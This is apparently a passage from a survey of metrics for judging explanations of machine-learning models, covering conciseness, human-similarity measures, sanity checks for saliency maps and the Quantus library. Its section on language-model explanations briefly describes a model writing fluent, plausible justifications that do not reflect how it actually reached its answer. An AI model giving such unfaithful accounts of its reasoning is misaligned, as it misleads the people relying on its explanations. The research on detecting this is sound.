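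Entropy and the Gini index usually agree on which of two explanations is more concise, but not always. For example, one explanation might divide the importance equally between two of four features, while another gives 0.79 to one feature and 0.07 to each of the others. The first is more concise by entropy because its value is lower (0.69 against 0.74), but the second is more concise by the Gini index because its value is higher (0.54 against 0.50). A reader would probably find the second explanation simpler only if they skipped the three small numbers.

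Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, propose effective complexity, which is the number of features a reader needs in order to know roughly what the model will do. They compute it as follows:

1. Rank the features by the size of their attributions.
2. Hold the top k features at their actual values and let all the others vary.
3. Run the model on the resulting inputs and compute the average loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the original one.
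4. Find the smallest k for which the average loss is below a chosen tolerance.

Entropy and the Gini index use only the numbers in the explanation, whereas effective complexity also requires running the model.

### The worked example and a concise wrong answer

The table below adds a fourth explanation, D, which gives all the importance to feature 4. Removing that feature does not change the model's output. To keep the arithmetic simple, the last column sets the other features to their baseline values instead of letting them vary, uses the drop in output as the loss, and allows a drop of up to 0.15.

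| | Attributions | Entropy (lower is more concise) | Gini index (higher is more concise) | Effective complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.10, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 2 |
| B | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 | 2 to 4 |
| C | 0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 | 1.02 | 0.40 | 3 or 4 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 3 or 4 |

Explanation D has the best possible entropy and Gini index, although it puts all its weight on the one feature that does not matter. Its correlation with the drops is −0.63, lower than C's. Explanation B, which had a perfect robustness score, has the worst entropy and Gini index.

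D scores poorly on effective complexity because keeping feature 4 preserves none of the output. The remaining drop is small enough only once features 1 and 2 are also kept, and D's ranking doesn't help the reader find them. A ranks features 1 and 2 first, and leaving out the other two lowers the output by only 0.10. The table gives ranges because the formula doesn't specify how to break ties.

The result also depends on the tolerance. If we allow a drop of 0.50, A needs only one feature, and if we allow only 0.05, it needs three or four. A model that relies on hundreds of features will have a high effective complexity however good the explanation is. Effective complexity therefore partly measures faithfulness and partly measures the model, which makes it harder to cheat but also harder to interpret as a measure of conciseness alone.

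Something like D may also occur in practice. *GANMEX* (2020) compares heatmaps that explain why an image network chose one class rather than another particular class. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline had a Gini index close to those of the best methods, but the researchers suspected that it scored well partly by hiding some key features. This could easily happen because Integrated Gradients multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so a pixel that is zero gets no importance even if the network relies on it.

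Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez show that counting the words with non-zero attributions can miss differences in conciseness. They trained a network to sort news excerpts by topic, with 89% accuracy, and explained its prediction for one excerpt with three methods. Each method gave non-zero attributions to 25 words, but the effective complexity was 17 for plain gradients, 13 for gradients multiplied by the input and 6 for Integrated Gradients.

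They then tested these numbers by keeping only the selected words and replacing the rest with random words from the dataset. The network's prediction stayed the same in 77%, 75% and 76% of cases respectively, so six words from Integrated Gradients did about as well as 17 from plain gradients. Integrated Gradients was worse at scoring individual words. Its attributions had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with the effect of varying each word on its own, compared with 0.35 for gradients multiplied by the input. It seems to have found the right group of words without ranking them well, although one excerpt is not much evidence.

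A program can also search for the smallest set of features that provably guarantees the prediction, instead of scoring a given ranking. Iser distinguishes two meanings of "smallest". Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a high income, and also anyone who has both low debt and a long job history. For an applicant with all three, "low debt and long job history" is smallest in the sense that neither reason is enough alone. "High income" is smallest in the stronger sense that no shorter explanation is sufficient. Finding such explanations is computationally hard even for collections of decision trees, and it requires an exact logical description of the model.

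Most methods fix the length of an explanation in advance. *LEMON* (2021), a method for explaining why a model classified two database records as describing the same thing, shows five features by default. In its tests, the number of features hardly affected faithfulness as long as it was at least three.

### What counts as one feature

Entropy and the Gini index don't depend on where the important features are. If a heatmap divides importance equally among 400 pixels, its entropy is ln 400, or about 6.0, whether the pixels form a 20-by-20 square or are scattered across the photograph. Most people would understand the square at a glance but make little sense of the scattered pixels.

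Scores also depend on the units into which a method divides the input. If LIME divides a photograph into 50 patches, the entropy cannot exceed 3.9, but it can reach 10.8 for a method that scores each of 50,000 pixels. Dividing each entropy by its maximum puts both on a scale from 0 to 1, but it does not make a patch and a pixel equally easy to understand.

The data also affect how sparse attributions are. Chalasani and colleagues note that most of a handwritten-digit image is black, so attributions can be sparse for any network. Training a network on deliberately altered images makes its attributions sparser, and they therefore report how much this training raises the Gini index rather than the index itself.

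Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez argue that researchers should score the features separately from the attributions, because either can make an explanation simpler. They measure the simplicity of the features with mutual information, how much one quantity reveals about another. Good simplified features discard most of the detail in the original input but keep what is relevant to the model's prediction.

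One example is a decision tree that identifies which of 12 copyists wrote a page of a medieval Bible. Replacing exact measurements with ranges, such as "between 0.33 and 0.71", reduced the information about the original features from 8.80 to 0.92, while the information about the tree's prediction fell only from 0.49 to 0.41. The explanation became easier to read and applied to more pages, since many pages share the same ranges, but the entropy of the attributions would not measure either improvement.

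### Rules and other kinds of explanation

Some explanations are rules rather than lists of numbers. Consider an invented set of rules for loans:

- If debt is high and job history is short, the applicant is risky.
- If the applicant is risky and income is low, refuse.
- If income is high, approve.

Subhash and colleagues describe several ways to measure the complexity of a rule set like this one. They include the number of rules (3 here), the width, which is the number of conditions in the longest rule (2 here), and the total number of conditions (5 here). Income appears in two of the rules, and repeated terms make a reader check several rules to find the one that applies.

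The last measure is the number of new concepts, or cognitive chunks, that the explanation introduces. "Risky" is one, because the reader has to learn what it means from the first rule before using it in the second. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) connects the term to research on memory. The letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA, because that leaves three items instead of nine. A new concept can therefore shorten an explanation, but the reader has to learn it first.

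Counts like these are not comparable across different kinds of explanation. A linear model with ten non-zero coefficients is not obviously simpler or more complex than a decision tree with ten nodes. *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles* (2025) describes a solution called decision complexity, the smallest number of parameters a classifier needs to make a prediction for one new case. A large decision tree can have low decision complexity because each case follows only one path through it.

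Another common measure is description length, the number of bits needed to write an explanation down. It is useful for explanations of what happens inside a language model, such as those produced by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal values as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Sparsity is usually measured by the number of entries active at once, which doesn't account for the size of the dictionary. Picking one entry out of 16,384 takes 14 bits, so listing 32 active entries takes 448. With 65,536 entries, each takes 16 bits, so listing 28 also takes 448. The second explanation has fewer parts but is no shorter, and its dictionary has four times as many entries to learn.

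The conciseness of a circuit, a part of the network that accounts for some behaviour, is measured by counting its components or connections. As with attributions, this does not measure whether the explanation is correct. A circuit with one connection is very concise, but it may reproduce almost none of the model's behaviour.

### Whether shorter explanations are easier to use

Narayanan and colleagues tested whether measures of rule size predict human effort. They recruited 600 people online, 100 for each of six experiments. Some participants saw a description of an alien's situation, rules about the alien's food preferences and a recommended meal, then said whether the meal was consistent with the rules. Others did the same task with symptoms and medicines. The experiments used aliens so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew about food or medicine.

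The experiments varied the number of rules (2, 6 or 10), terms in each rule's outcome (2 or 5), new concepts (1 to 5) and times a condition appeared (1 to 5). The researchers wrote the rules themselves so they could change one thing at a time. They excluded people who failed the practice questions, leaving 452 participants.

The table shows the estimated change in response time, for correct answers only.

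| Change to the explanation | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | +3.8 seconds | +3.3 seconds |
| One more term in the outcome | +1.3 seconds | +1.7 seconds |
| One more new concept | +8.4 seconds | +4.6 seconds |
| One more repetition of a condition | +2.4 seconds | +2.1 seconds |
| Spelling concepts out instead of naming them | −15.3 seconds | −11.8 seconds |

Going from 2 rules to 10 added about half a minute and lowered people's rating of the explanation by around 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. Adding terms to the outcome had no statistically significant effect after correcting for the number of tests. These results support counting rules and new concepts, but suggest that a metric should not weight every kind of length equally.

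The last row of the table shows that people were much faster when a phrase such as "checking the news or coughing" was written out wherever it was needed than when one rule named it "windy" and other rules used the name. The researchers had expected the opposite. A definition adds a rule, which may explain part of the slowdown, but the effect was several times that of an ordinary extra rule. Following a reference from one rule to another seems to be hard in itself. The loan example would probably be better without "risky", using "if debt is high, job history is short and income is low, refuse" instead, even though this makes the longest rule wider.

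The length of an explanation had little effect on accuracy. In the medicine version, people made slightly more mistakes when explanations had more rules and slightly fewer when they had more new concepts, perhaps because harder explanations made people concentrate. The instructions put accuracy before speed, and the practice questions had already removed careless participants, so harder explanations would mostly make people slower. People in a hurry might make more mistakes instead.

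*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a later study by largely the same group, added two tasks in which people worked out the system's answer themselves and judged whether a change to the input would make a correct answer wrong. New concepts again affected performance more than repeated terms did, across all the tasks and both subject areas, so the earlier result was not limited to checking a recommendation.

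Narayanan and colleagues discuss the 2017 version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which longer explanations did reduce accuracy. Participants, who had to predict the output of a model of housing prices, also did worse when the model was a black box, even after seeing many examples. The effect of length may differ from that in the alien experiments because working out a price leaves more room for error than answering yes or no.

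An explanation can also be easy to use without being useful. Narayanan and colleagues cite work by Kulesza and others on recommendation systems, where people needed complete explanations to understand accurately how the system worked. They also cite a study of medical decision support by Bussone and others, in which very detailed explanations made clinicians trust the system more but also rely on it too much. Short or missing explanations prevented over-reliance but lowered trust. A hospital might therefore choose short explanations to help its doctors catch the system's mistakes, rather than to save reading time.

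## How similarity to human explanations is measured

Human similarity metrics need data from people, unlike robustness and conciseness metrics, because someone has to record what a person would give as the reason for a label. People outline objects in photographs, mark words in a text or rate finished explanations. Papers usually call this similarity plausibility. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes plausibility as desirable because people accept plausible explanations more readily and find them easier to interpret.

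### Outlines of objects

Many image collections already contain boxes or outlines that people have drawn around objects, so researchers can score heatmaps without recruiting anyone. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the simplest test, the Pointing Game. Researchers name a category that appears in the photograph, such as "dog", compute the heatmap for it and find the highest point. If that point lies on a dog, it is a hit. The score is the share of hits, averaged over the categories. Zhang and colleagues widened every outline by 15 pixels so that small errors in coarse heatmaps would not count as misses.

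The table gives their results in percent for the network GoogleNet on two photograph collections, PASCAL VOC and COCO. An image counts as difficult if the named category covers less than a quarter of it and at least one other category is present.

| Heatmap | PASCAL VOC: all | PASCAL VOC: difficult | COCO: all | COCO: difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always point at the center) | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
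| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Class activation map, a forerunner of Grad-CAM | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so pointing at the center scores 69.5% on PASCAL VOC without any explanation. On another network, layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1%, slightly worse than the center. A score of 70% on this collection is therefore no evidence for a method. The *User guidelines* for Quantus, a software library of explanation metrics, recommend scoring a random explanation as a control, and the center of the image serves the same purpose here.

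The Pointing Game uses only the highest point of the heatmap. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) introduced two metrics that use more of the heatmap. The mask is the set of pixels inside the outline.

Relevance Mass Accuracy = attribution inside the mask / attribution in the whole image

Relevance Rank Accuracy = share of the K highest-ranked pixels that lie inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask

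In the four-feature example, the person marked features 2 and 3, so these two features are the mask.

| | Attributions | Pointing Game | Mass Accuracy | Rank Accuracy | Correlation with drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.10, 0, 0 | miss | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | tie | 0.50 | 0 to 1 | undefined |
| C | 0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 | hit | 0.90 | 1 | −0.22 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 1 | miss | 0 | 0 or 0.50 | −0.63 |

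C scores highest on all three human-similarity metrics, although its correlation with the drops is negative. A and D both have a low Mass Accuracy, but A is the most faithful explanation and D the least, so a low score does not show whether an explanation is wrong. B gets 0.50 only because the person marked half the features. An explanation that spreads importance evenly always gets a score equal to the share of the input that the mask covers, so large masks inflate the metric.

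An older measure, intersection over union (IoU), keeps the pixels above some threshold and divides their overlap with the mask by the total area the two cover. Arras and colleagues object that this rewards a heatmap for covering the whole object, when the classifier may use only part of it. The choice of measure can also change how methods rank. Contrastive Excitation Backprop scored highest in the Pointing Game, but when Zhang and colleagues drew boxes around the bright areas of heatmaps and compared them with human boxes, it was wrong 57.0% of the time, compared with 41.6% for gradients and 38.7% for the non-contrastive version. The contrastive version tends to highlight just the most distinctive part of an object, which helps with pointing but makes its boxes less accurate.

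All these metrics assume that the evidence for a label lies on the labeled object. In one photograph from Zhang and colleagues, the heatmap for "sink" peaked on the faucet, which counts as a miss. But faucets and sinks usually appear together, so the network may have used the faucet to recognize the sink. In a network they trained on photo tags, the heatmap for "father" concentrated mostly on the child. That heatmap would count as wrong if it were compared with an outline of the man, even though a child is good evidence that a man is a father.

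Arras and colleagues avoid the problem with computer-generated scenes. Each of their 10,000 images shows 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain gray surface, and a network answers questions about it, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The rendering software supplies an exact mask of the sphere, the background contains no information, and a different question about the same image should produce a different heatmap. The right mask is still debatable for harder questions. If the question is how many objects are to the left of the gray cube, the mask could include only the cube or also the objects to its left, so Arras and colleagues provide several masks for each such question.

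Arras and colleagues also had to reduce the three color values of each pixel to a single importance score. They tried ten ways and report the best one for each method and metric. Choosing the best one requires a mask, which ordinary photographs don't have, so these scores are probably a little high.

In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) arrange four ordinary photographs in a square, two from the class being explained and two from other classes. Positive attribution should fall on the first two and negative attribution on the others. Suppose an explanation of "cat" puts 6 units of positive attribution and 4 of negative attribution on the cats, and 2 units of positive attribution on the cars. Its precision is 6 / (6 + 2), or 0.75, and its recall is 6 / (6 + 4), or 0.60. The method needs only class labels, not outlines, but it assumes that a photograph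 of a car contains little evidence for "cat". Explanation methods that never give negative numbers can only have a precision score.

Outlines require more expertise in medicine, where a specialist has to mark the lesion. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) compared heatmaps with marked lesions and found that those from Ablation-CAM overlapped with the lesions much more than those from Eigen-CAM. Both methods are related to Grad-CAM. The study concludes that a method's explanations can be consistent but less plausible, and suggests also using looser masks that include indirect signs near the lesion.

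### Marked words

For text, people mark the words that justify a label, and researchers compare these human rationales with the words an explanation selects. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark by DeYoung and others, uses several scores for this comparison. For example, a person might label the invented film review "The acting was good but the plot was dull and predictable" as negative and mark "plot was dull and predictable", while an explanation selects "good", "dull" and "predictable".

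- Precision is the share of the selected words that the person marked, here 2 of 3.
- Recall is the share of the marked words that the explanation selected, here 2 of 5.
- Token F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.50.
- IoU is the 2 shared words divided by the 6 different words that either of them chose, or 0.33. *ERASER* computes it for whole phrases and uses it to give credit for partial matches.

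The explanation loses points for leaving out "was" and "and", which express no opinion. Different people would also mark different amounts of the sentence, which changes the score even if they agree about the reason.

Feature attributions give each word a score instead of selecting words, so *ERASER* lowers a threshold step by step from the highest score and records precision and recall at each step. The area under the resulting precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is high if the words that humans marked have the highest scores.

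Researchers can sometimes use grammar instead of asking people to mark words. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes a test by Ding and Koehn that uses words that must agree with each other. In "the keys to the cabinet are missing", for example, "are" is plural because of "keys", so an explanation of why a language model chose "are" should highlight "keys" and not "cabinet". But a model can also get the verb right by a shortcut, and then the grammatically correct explanation doesn't accurately show how the model chose it.

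*ERASER* notes that human rationales are generally sufficient to justify the label but do not always include all the evidence. A reader who has found two clearly negative sentences in a review need not mark a third. If the model relied on the third, a faithful explanation would include it and lose precision. The benchmark therefore includes complete rationales for part of the test data in some datasets.

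This may explain some of the large differences between tasks. *Why do you think that?* (2020) lists scores for models that first select parts of a text and then predict the label from them. One model by DeYoung and others had a token F1 of 81.2% when checking claims against encyclopedia text but only 14.5% on film reviews, although it predicted the labels about equally well (87.7% and 86.0%). On film reviews, an older model by Lei and others had higher scores for label prediction (92.0%) and token F1 (32.2%), but a lower IoU-based score (1.2% compared with 7.5%). A model can thus predict labels well from words that people did not mark, and token F1 and the IoU-based score can rank two models differently.

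### Ratings and a program that predicts them

Researchers can also ask people to judge finished explanations. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) builds on an earlier study in which a clinician judged short extracts from hospital discharge summaries as explanations. Such a study is hard to repeat with new explanations, so the paper trained a classifier to predict the clinician's judgments. It also points out that an explanation can be plausible to a specialist but not to a layperson.

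Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, did this on a much larger scale for images and called the result PASTA. They took 250 images from each of four collections: indoor scenes; everyday objects and animals; cats, dogs and cars only; and monuments in different architectural styles. They used seven classifiers and 20 explanation methods. Fourteen produce heatmaps, and six produce lists of concepts, such as "wheel" or "beak", that counted towards the label. Many methods work with more than one classifier, which gave 46 combinations. People rated about 21 of these for each image.

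The 24 raters all lived in India and were between 19 and 37 years old. A psychologist helped to design the procedure, and the raters had a training session and weekly meetings to clear up confusion. Five people rated each of the 21,100 explanations on six questions, using a five-point scale, for a total of 633,000 ratings. That comes to about 4,400 explanations per person, although the paper gives the number as 147. The questions were:

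1. Is the explanation consistent with how the rater would explain the class?
2. Can the explanation be trusted?
3. Is it easy to understand?
4. Could many people understand it, whatever their age, gender, country or culture?
5. How much does it change after a light change to the image that leaves the prediction the same?
6. How much does it change after a strong change that alters the prediction?

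Only question 1 directly measures similarity to human explanations. Its average answer was 2.83, compared with 3.46 for ease of understanding, so people often understood an explanation without agreeing with it. They preferred heatmaps to lists of concepts on the first five questions.

The ratings depended heavily on the classifier. FullGrad, a gradient-based method, had the highest average of all on question 1 with the convolutional network ResNet50 (3.50), but only 2.28 with the transformer ViT. The paper names LIME and SHAP as favorites because they were often among individual raters' top 12 methods, but LIME's averages on question 1 were 2.51, 2.75 and 3.00 on the three classifiers, near or below the overall average.

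Eigen-CAM scored higher than Ablation-CAM on question 1 with all three classifiers used to test both methods. With CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, the scores were 3.27 and 2.03. In the lesion study, their order was reversed. The studies used different images and classifiers, so they do not contradict each other, but measuring overlap with a specialist's outline and asking people are not safe substitutes for each other.

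Kazmierczak and colleagues then built a program that predicts the ratings:

1. Draw the heatmap over the image and feed the picture to a pretrained model that handles both images and text, which turns it into a list of numbers. For a concept explanation, feed in the names of the top 15 concepts instead.
2. Add the label that the classifier predicted.
3. Train a small network to predict the most common of the five ratings from these numbers.
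4. Test it on images and explanation methods that did not appear in the training data.

The table shows how well the best overall version agreed with the raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The human column gives one rater's agreement with the most common rating. The other three columns give the correlation between people's ratings and computed metrics.

| Question | Predictor's agreement | Human agreement | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with max-sensitivity | Correlation with Gini index |
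|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Consistent with own explanation | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.11 | −0.26 | −0.14 |
| 2. Can be trusted | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.11 | −0.26 | −0.13 |
| 3. Easy to understand | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.08 | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| 4. Understandable to many | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.08 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| 5. Change after light alteration | 0.18 | 0.85 | −0.07 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| 6. Change after strong alteration | 0.17 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

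The predictor is moderately good on the first two questions and poor on the others. The human figures are a little too high for a fair comparison, because each rater's own vote helped determine the most common rating, but this can't explain such a large gap. So a researcher could use the predictor to compare methods over many images, but not to judge a single explanation.

Kazmierczak and colleagues also checked the predictor against an earlier benchmark by Yang and others, which measures how far heatmaps are from those of a program that imitates people. They describe the rankings as consistent. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, is clearly last in both. But RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records the classifier's output, is well ahead of Grad-CAM in the benchmark, while Grad-CAM is very slightly ahead in the predictor's ranking (3.15 to 3.11).

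The correlations with faithfulness are close to zero. The table shows the most favorable of four versions of the faithfulness score, which replaces parts of the image with black patches. The other three gave correlations of 0.03 or 0.04 for question 1. The low correlations suggest that people's ratings contain almost no information about whether an explanation is faithful, which makes sense because raters cannot see what the classifier computed. But the faithfulness scores barely differed between methods. In one version, heatmap methods averaged between 0.11 and 0.15 on ResNet50 and about 0.02 on ViT and CLIP. If the methods were about equally faithful, people had little chance to prefer the more faithful ones.

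People gave slightly lower ratings to more concise heatmaps, even for ease of understanding, contrary to the assumption behind the Gini index. Their judgments of how much an explanation had changed had little relation to max-sensitivity. This last comparison is inexact because the raters saw crops, blurs and color changes, while the metric used random noise.

Fifteen of the raters also drew boxes around the parts of an image that supported the label. Their ratings did not correlate with the total attribution inside the box, but correlated somewhat with the attribution outside it. Mass Accuracy might correlate better with ratings because it uses the share of attribution inside the mask, not the total. Still, the missing correlation is another reason not to treat outlines and ratings as interchangeable. For concept explanations, ratings were slightly higher when the concepts resembled what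 the raters had written themselves.

### Plausible explanations that are not faithful

The main objection to all these metrics is that a person's reasons for a label need not be the model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) from faithfulness, and warn against treating one as evidence of the other. In their example, a second component learns from human explanations to write explanations of the model's decisions. Its training rewards it for sounding like a person, but nothing ensures that the text matches what the model did. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a decision has legal consequences, because people will believe it.

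A loan applicant would question an odd explanation, such as "your application arrived on a Tuesday", but she would have no reason to doubt a false one that cites her debt.

A faithful explanation can also look wrong. Arras and colleagues cite image classifiers that failed to recognize a cow on a beach and labeled an empty green hillside as a herd of sheep. In the hillside image, a faithful heatmap for "sheep" would highlight grass.

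PASTA includes a small demonstration of what happens when explanations are optimized for plausibility. Kazmierczak and colleagues changed RISE to weight its masks by both the predicted human rating and the classifier's output. With some weight on the rating, the heatmaps became slightly more precise. With all the weight on it, they showed false areas of interest and left out real ones. Using the predicted ratings only to choose the best explanation for each image did no obvious harm. The average Faithfulness Correlation of the chosen explanations was 0.063, compared with 0.058 over all methods, but both values are so low that faithfulness had little room to fall.

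In a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argue that plausibility is an incentive of whoever gives an explanation, not a property of the explanation itself. People explain things to teach, to check someone's understanding, to assign blame or to persuade, and being convincing is the goal only when they want to persuade. They conclude that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue.

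Similarity to human explanations still seems worth measuring. An explanation that nobody can relate to anything they know is of little use, even if it is faithful. More importantly, people often discover that a model relies on the wrong thing when its explanation doesn't match human reasons. For example, one classifier recognized posts about atheism by the word "Posting". Its explanation would have had a very low token F1, but it was useful because it differed so much from the reasons a person would give.

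A mismatch with human explanations reveals a problem with the model only if the model's explanation is faithful, so researchers should first establish that the explanation method is reasonably faithful. They can then use human similarity to score the model, treating a low value as a sign of a spurious cue. Using human similarity to choose between explanation methods is riskier, because it favors methods that hide such cues. The exception is a task like the computer-generated scenes, where the designers have removed most of the other evidence the model could have used.

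### Testing whether a heatmap depends on the model

A heatmap can look convincing because it traces the outlines in the photograph, which an ordinary edge detector can do without any classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that catches such heatmaps. A network's weights contain everything it has learned, so an explanation of the network ought to change if the weights do. For the function f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient explanation is simply (w₁, w₂), and new weights give a new explanation. The test for a neural network works as follows:

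1. Compute the heatmap for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the heatmap again.
3. Randomize the next layer as well and repeat, until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new heatmap with the original, using the correlation between their pixel rankings, SSIM or a similar measure.

If the heatmaps stay similar, the method fails the test. A second version randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others intact. In a related test, researchers shuffle the labels of the training images, train a new network on them and check that its heatmaps differ from the original network's.

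According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that the heatmaps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not depend on the weights or the training data, although both methods did well on other metrics. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative signals at each layer on the way back to the image. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to randomization. For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized.

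These results are less conclusive than they look. A method that returned new random numbers every time would get a perfect score, since its heatmaps would never resemble each other. The test therefore favors noisy heatmaps over smooth ones, regardless of quality. Arras and colleagues add that the test uses a random network rather than the one people want explained, so it can serve as an additional check but does not show whether a heatmap correctly explains a real prediction.

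*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions what failing a sanity check means, because the result depends on the images. If a photograph shows little besides one object, the heatmaps of a trained and a random network may both highlight that object because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper instead combines two objects in each image, such as a shape and a digit, and trains one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. A good method should highlight a different object for each network. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both did, so the paper concludes that such tests give no reason to prefer one over the other.

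The two findings are compatible. Guided backpropagation's heatmaps may depend on which object a network uses and still show similar outlines for a trained and a random network when there is only one object. A failed test is therefore a reason to examine the method more closely, but it doesn't prove that the heatmaps are unrelated to the model.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the original test to a new image network and found low similarity after randomization, which the paper presents as support for its heatmaps. The ordinary correlation was higher than the rank correlation, so the strictness of the test depends partly on the similarity measure.

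### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain its answer in sentences. Because it has learned from human writing, it will tend to give reasons that a person would give, which widens the gap between plausible and faithful explanations. The model resembles Jacovi and Goldberg's system that learned to write explanations from human examples, except that the language model produces both the answer and the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that such an explanation can be fluent and persuasive but omit the intermediate computations that led to the answer.

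*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) measures the faithfulness and plausibility of explanations from six models, using questions that require common sense. Another language model judges plausibility. It reads the question, the answer, the explanation and some good explanations for reference, then answers six questions about the explanation's quality with agree (1), neutral (0) or disagree (−1). The total lies between −6 and 6, and the researchers average it over three runs. To justify using a model as the judge, they cite Chen and others, who found a strong correlation between the preferences of people and models.

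For faithfulness, they use activation patching, which changes values inside the model:

1. Run the model on the original question and store its internal values.
2. Alter an important word in the question and run the model again, so that its original answer becomes less likely.
3. Put some of the stored values back and record how far the original answer recovers. A large recovery means that those values matter for the answer.
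4. Do the same for the explanation, and check whether the same values matter for both.

If the answer and the explanation depend on different parts of the computation, the explanation probably does not describe how the model reached the answer. Dependence on the same parts is weaker evidence that the explanation is accurate, because both could depend on the same word in the question while the explanation misdescribes how the model used it.

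The judge cannot detect either problem because it sees only text. If a model picked an answer because it was listed first and then wrote a sensible argument for it, the argument could get the full 6 points. Researchers have no agreed faithfulness metric for catching this either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that the available tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

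## The classifications of Hedström et al. and Chen et al. compared

The metrics described so far come from dozens of papers, which often use the same name for different formulas or different names for the same formula. Two groups of researchers have tried to classify them. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022) collected metrics in a software library, *Quantus*, and sorted them into six categories. Subhash and colleagues collected formulas from research papers and grouped them under four properties. Many people cite their paper as Chen et al. (2022) because an earlier version listed Zixi Chen first. A later version lists Varshini Subhash first, and the two contributed equally.

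### Six categories of metrics in Quantus

Hedström and colleagues built Quantus because researchers kept inventing their own tests and running them with different settings, which led to different and sometimes contradictory results. They also object that many papers base their conclusions on one kind of test, or on a few heatmaps that look right to the researchers. Among other libraries, Captum and AIX360 each had two metrics for scoring explanations and TorchRay had one, whereas Quantus had 27.

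Version 0.6.0 has 37, according to the list in Quantus' *A toolkit to evaluate neural network explanations*.

| Category | What its metrics test | Better score | Metrics in the paper | Metrics in version 0.6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Do features with higher attributions affect the model's output more? | Higher | 9 | 12 |
| Robustness | Does the explanation stay similar when the input changes slightly and the output hardly changes? | Lower | 4 | 8 |
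| Localization | Does the attribution lie in a region of interest, such as an outlined object? | Higher | 6 | 7 |
| Complexity | Does the explanation use few features? | Lower | 3 | 3 |
| Randomization | Does the explanation change when the model's weights or the labels become random? | Higher | 2 | 4 |
| Axiomatic | Does the explanation obey a particular mathematical rule? | Higher | 3 | 3 |

One axiomatic metric, Completeness, checks whether the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and its output on the baseline input. In the four-feature example, setting all the features to their baseline values lowers the output by 1.00, and the attributions in each of explanations A, B, C and D add up to 1. All four therefore pass, even D, which gives all the importance to a feature with no effect, because Completeness checks only the total and not how it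 is divided among the features. The doubled version of A fails because its attributions add up to 2.

Another axiomatic metric, Input Invariance, shifts the input by a constant and requires the attributions to stay the same if the model's output does. Suppose a model returns 2x and the input is 3, so the output is 6. If we add 1 to the input and change the model to 2x − 2, the output is still 6. The gradient method passes because the gradient is 2 both times, but multiplying the gradient by the input fails because the result rises from 6 to 8.

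The randomization category contains the test that randomizes a network's weights layer by layer and the Random Logit Test, which compares the explanation for one class with that for another class chosen at random. A heatmap that traces every object in a photograph would do badly on the second test because it would look the same for "cat" and "dog". Two newer metrics are meant to fix the layer-by-layer test. One averages the explanations over noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which should reduce the advantage noisy heatmaps have in the original test. The other measures how much the explanation's entropy rises when the whole network is randomized.

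The six categories became clear to the developers while they were programming the metrics, according to Quantus' *A metrics toolkit to evaluate neural network explanations*, the page of an early release. The boundaries are therefore a little loose. For example, two metrics by Dasgupta and others have nearly the same description but are in different categories. Consistency, in the robustness category, measures how often inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. Sufficiency, in the faithfulness category, measures the extent to which inputs with similar explanations get the same prediction. Neither description mentions small changes to the input, which define the robustness category.

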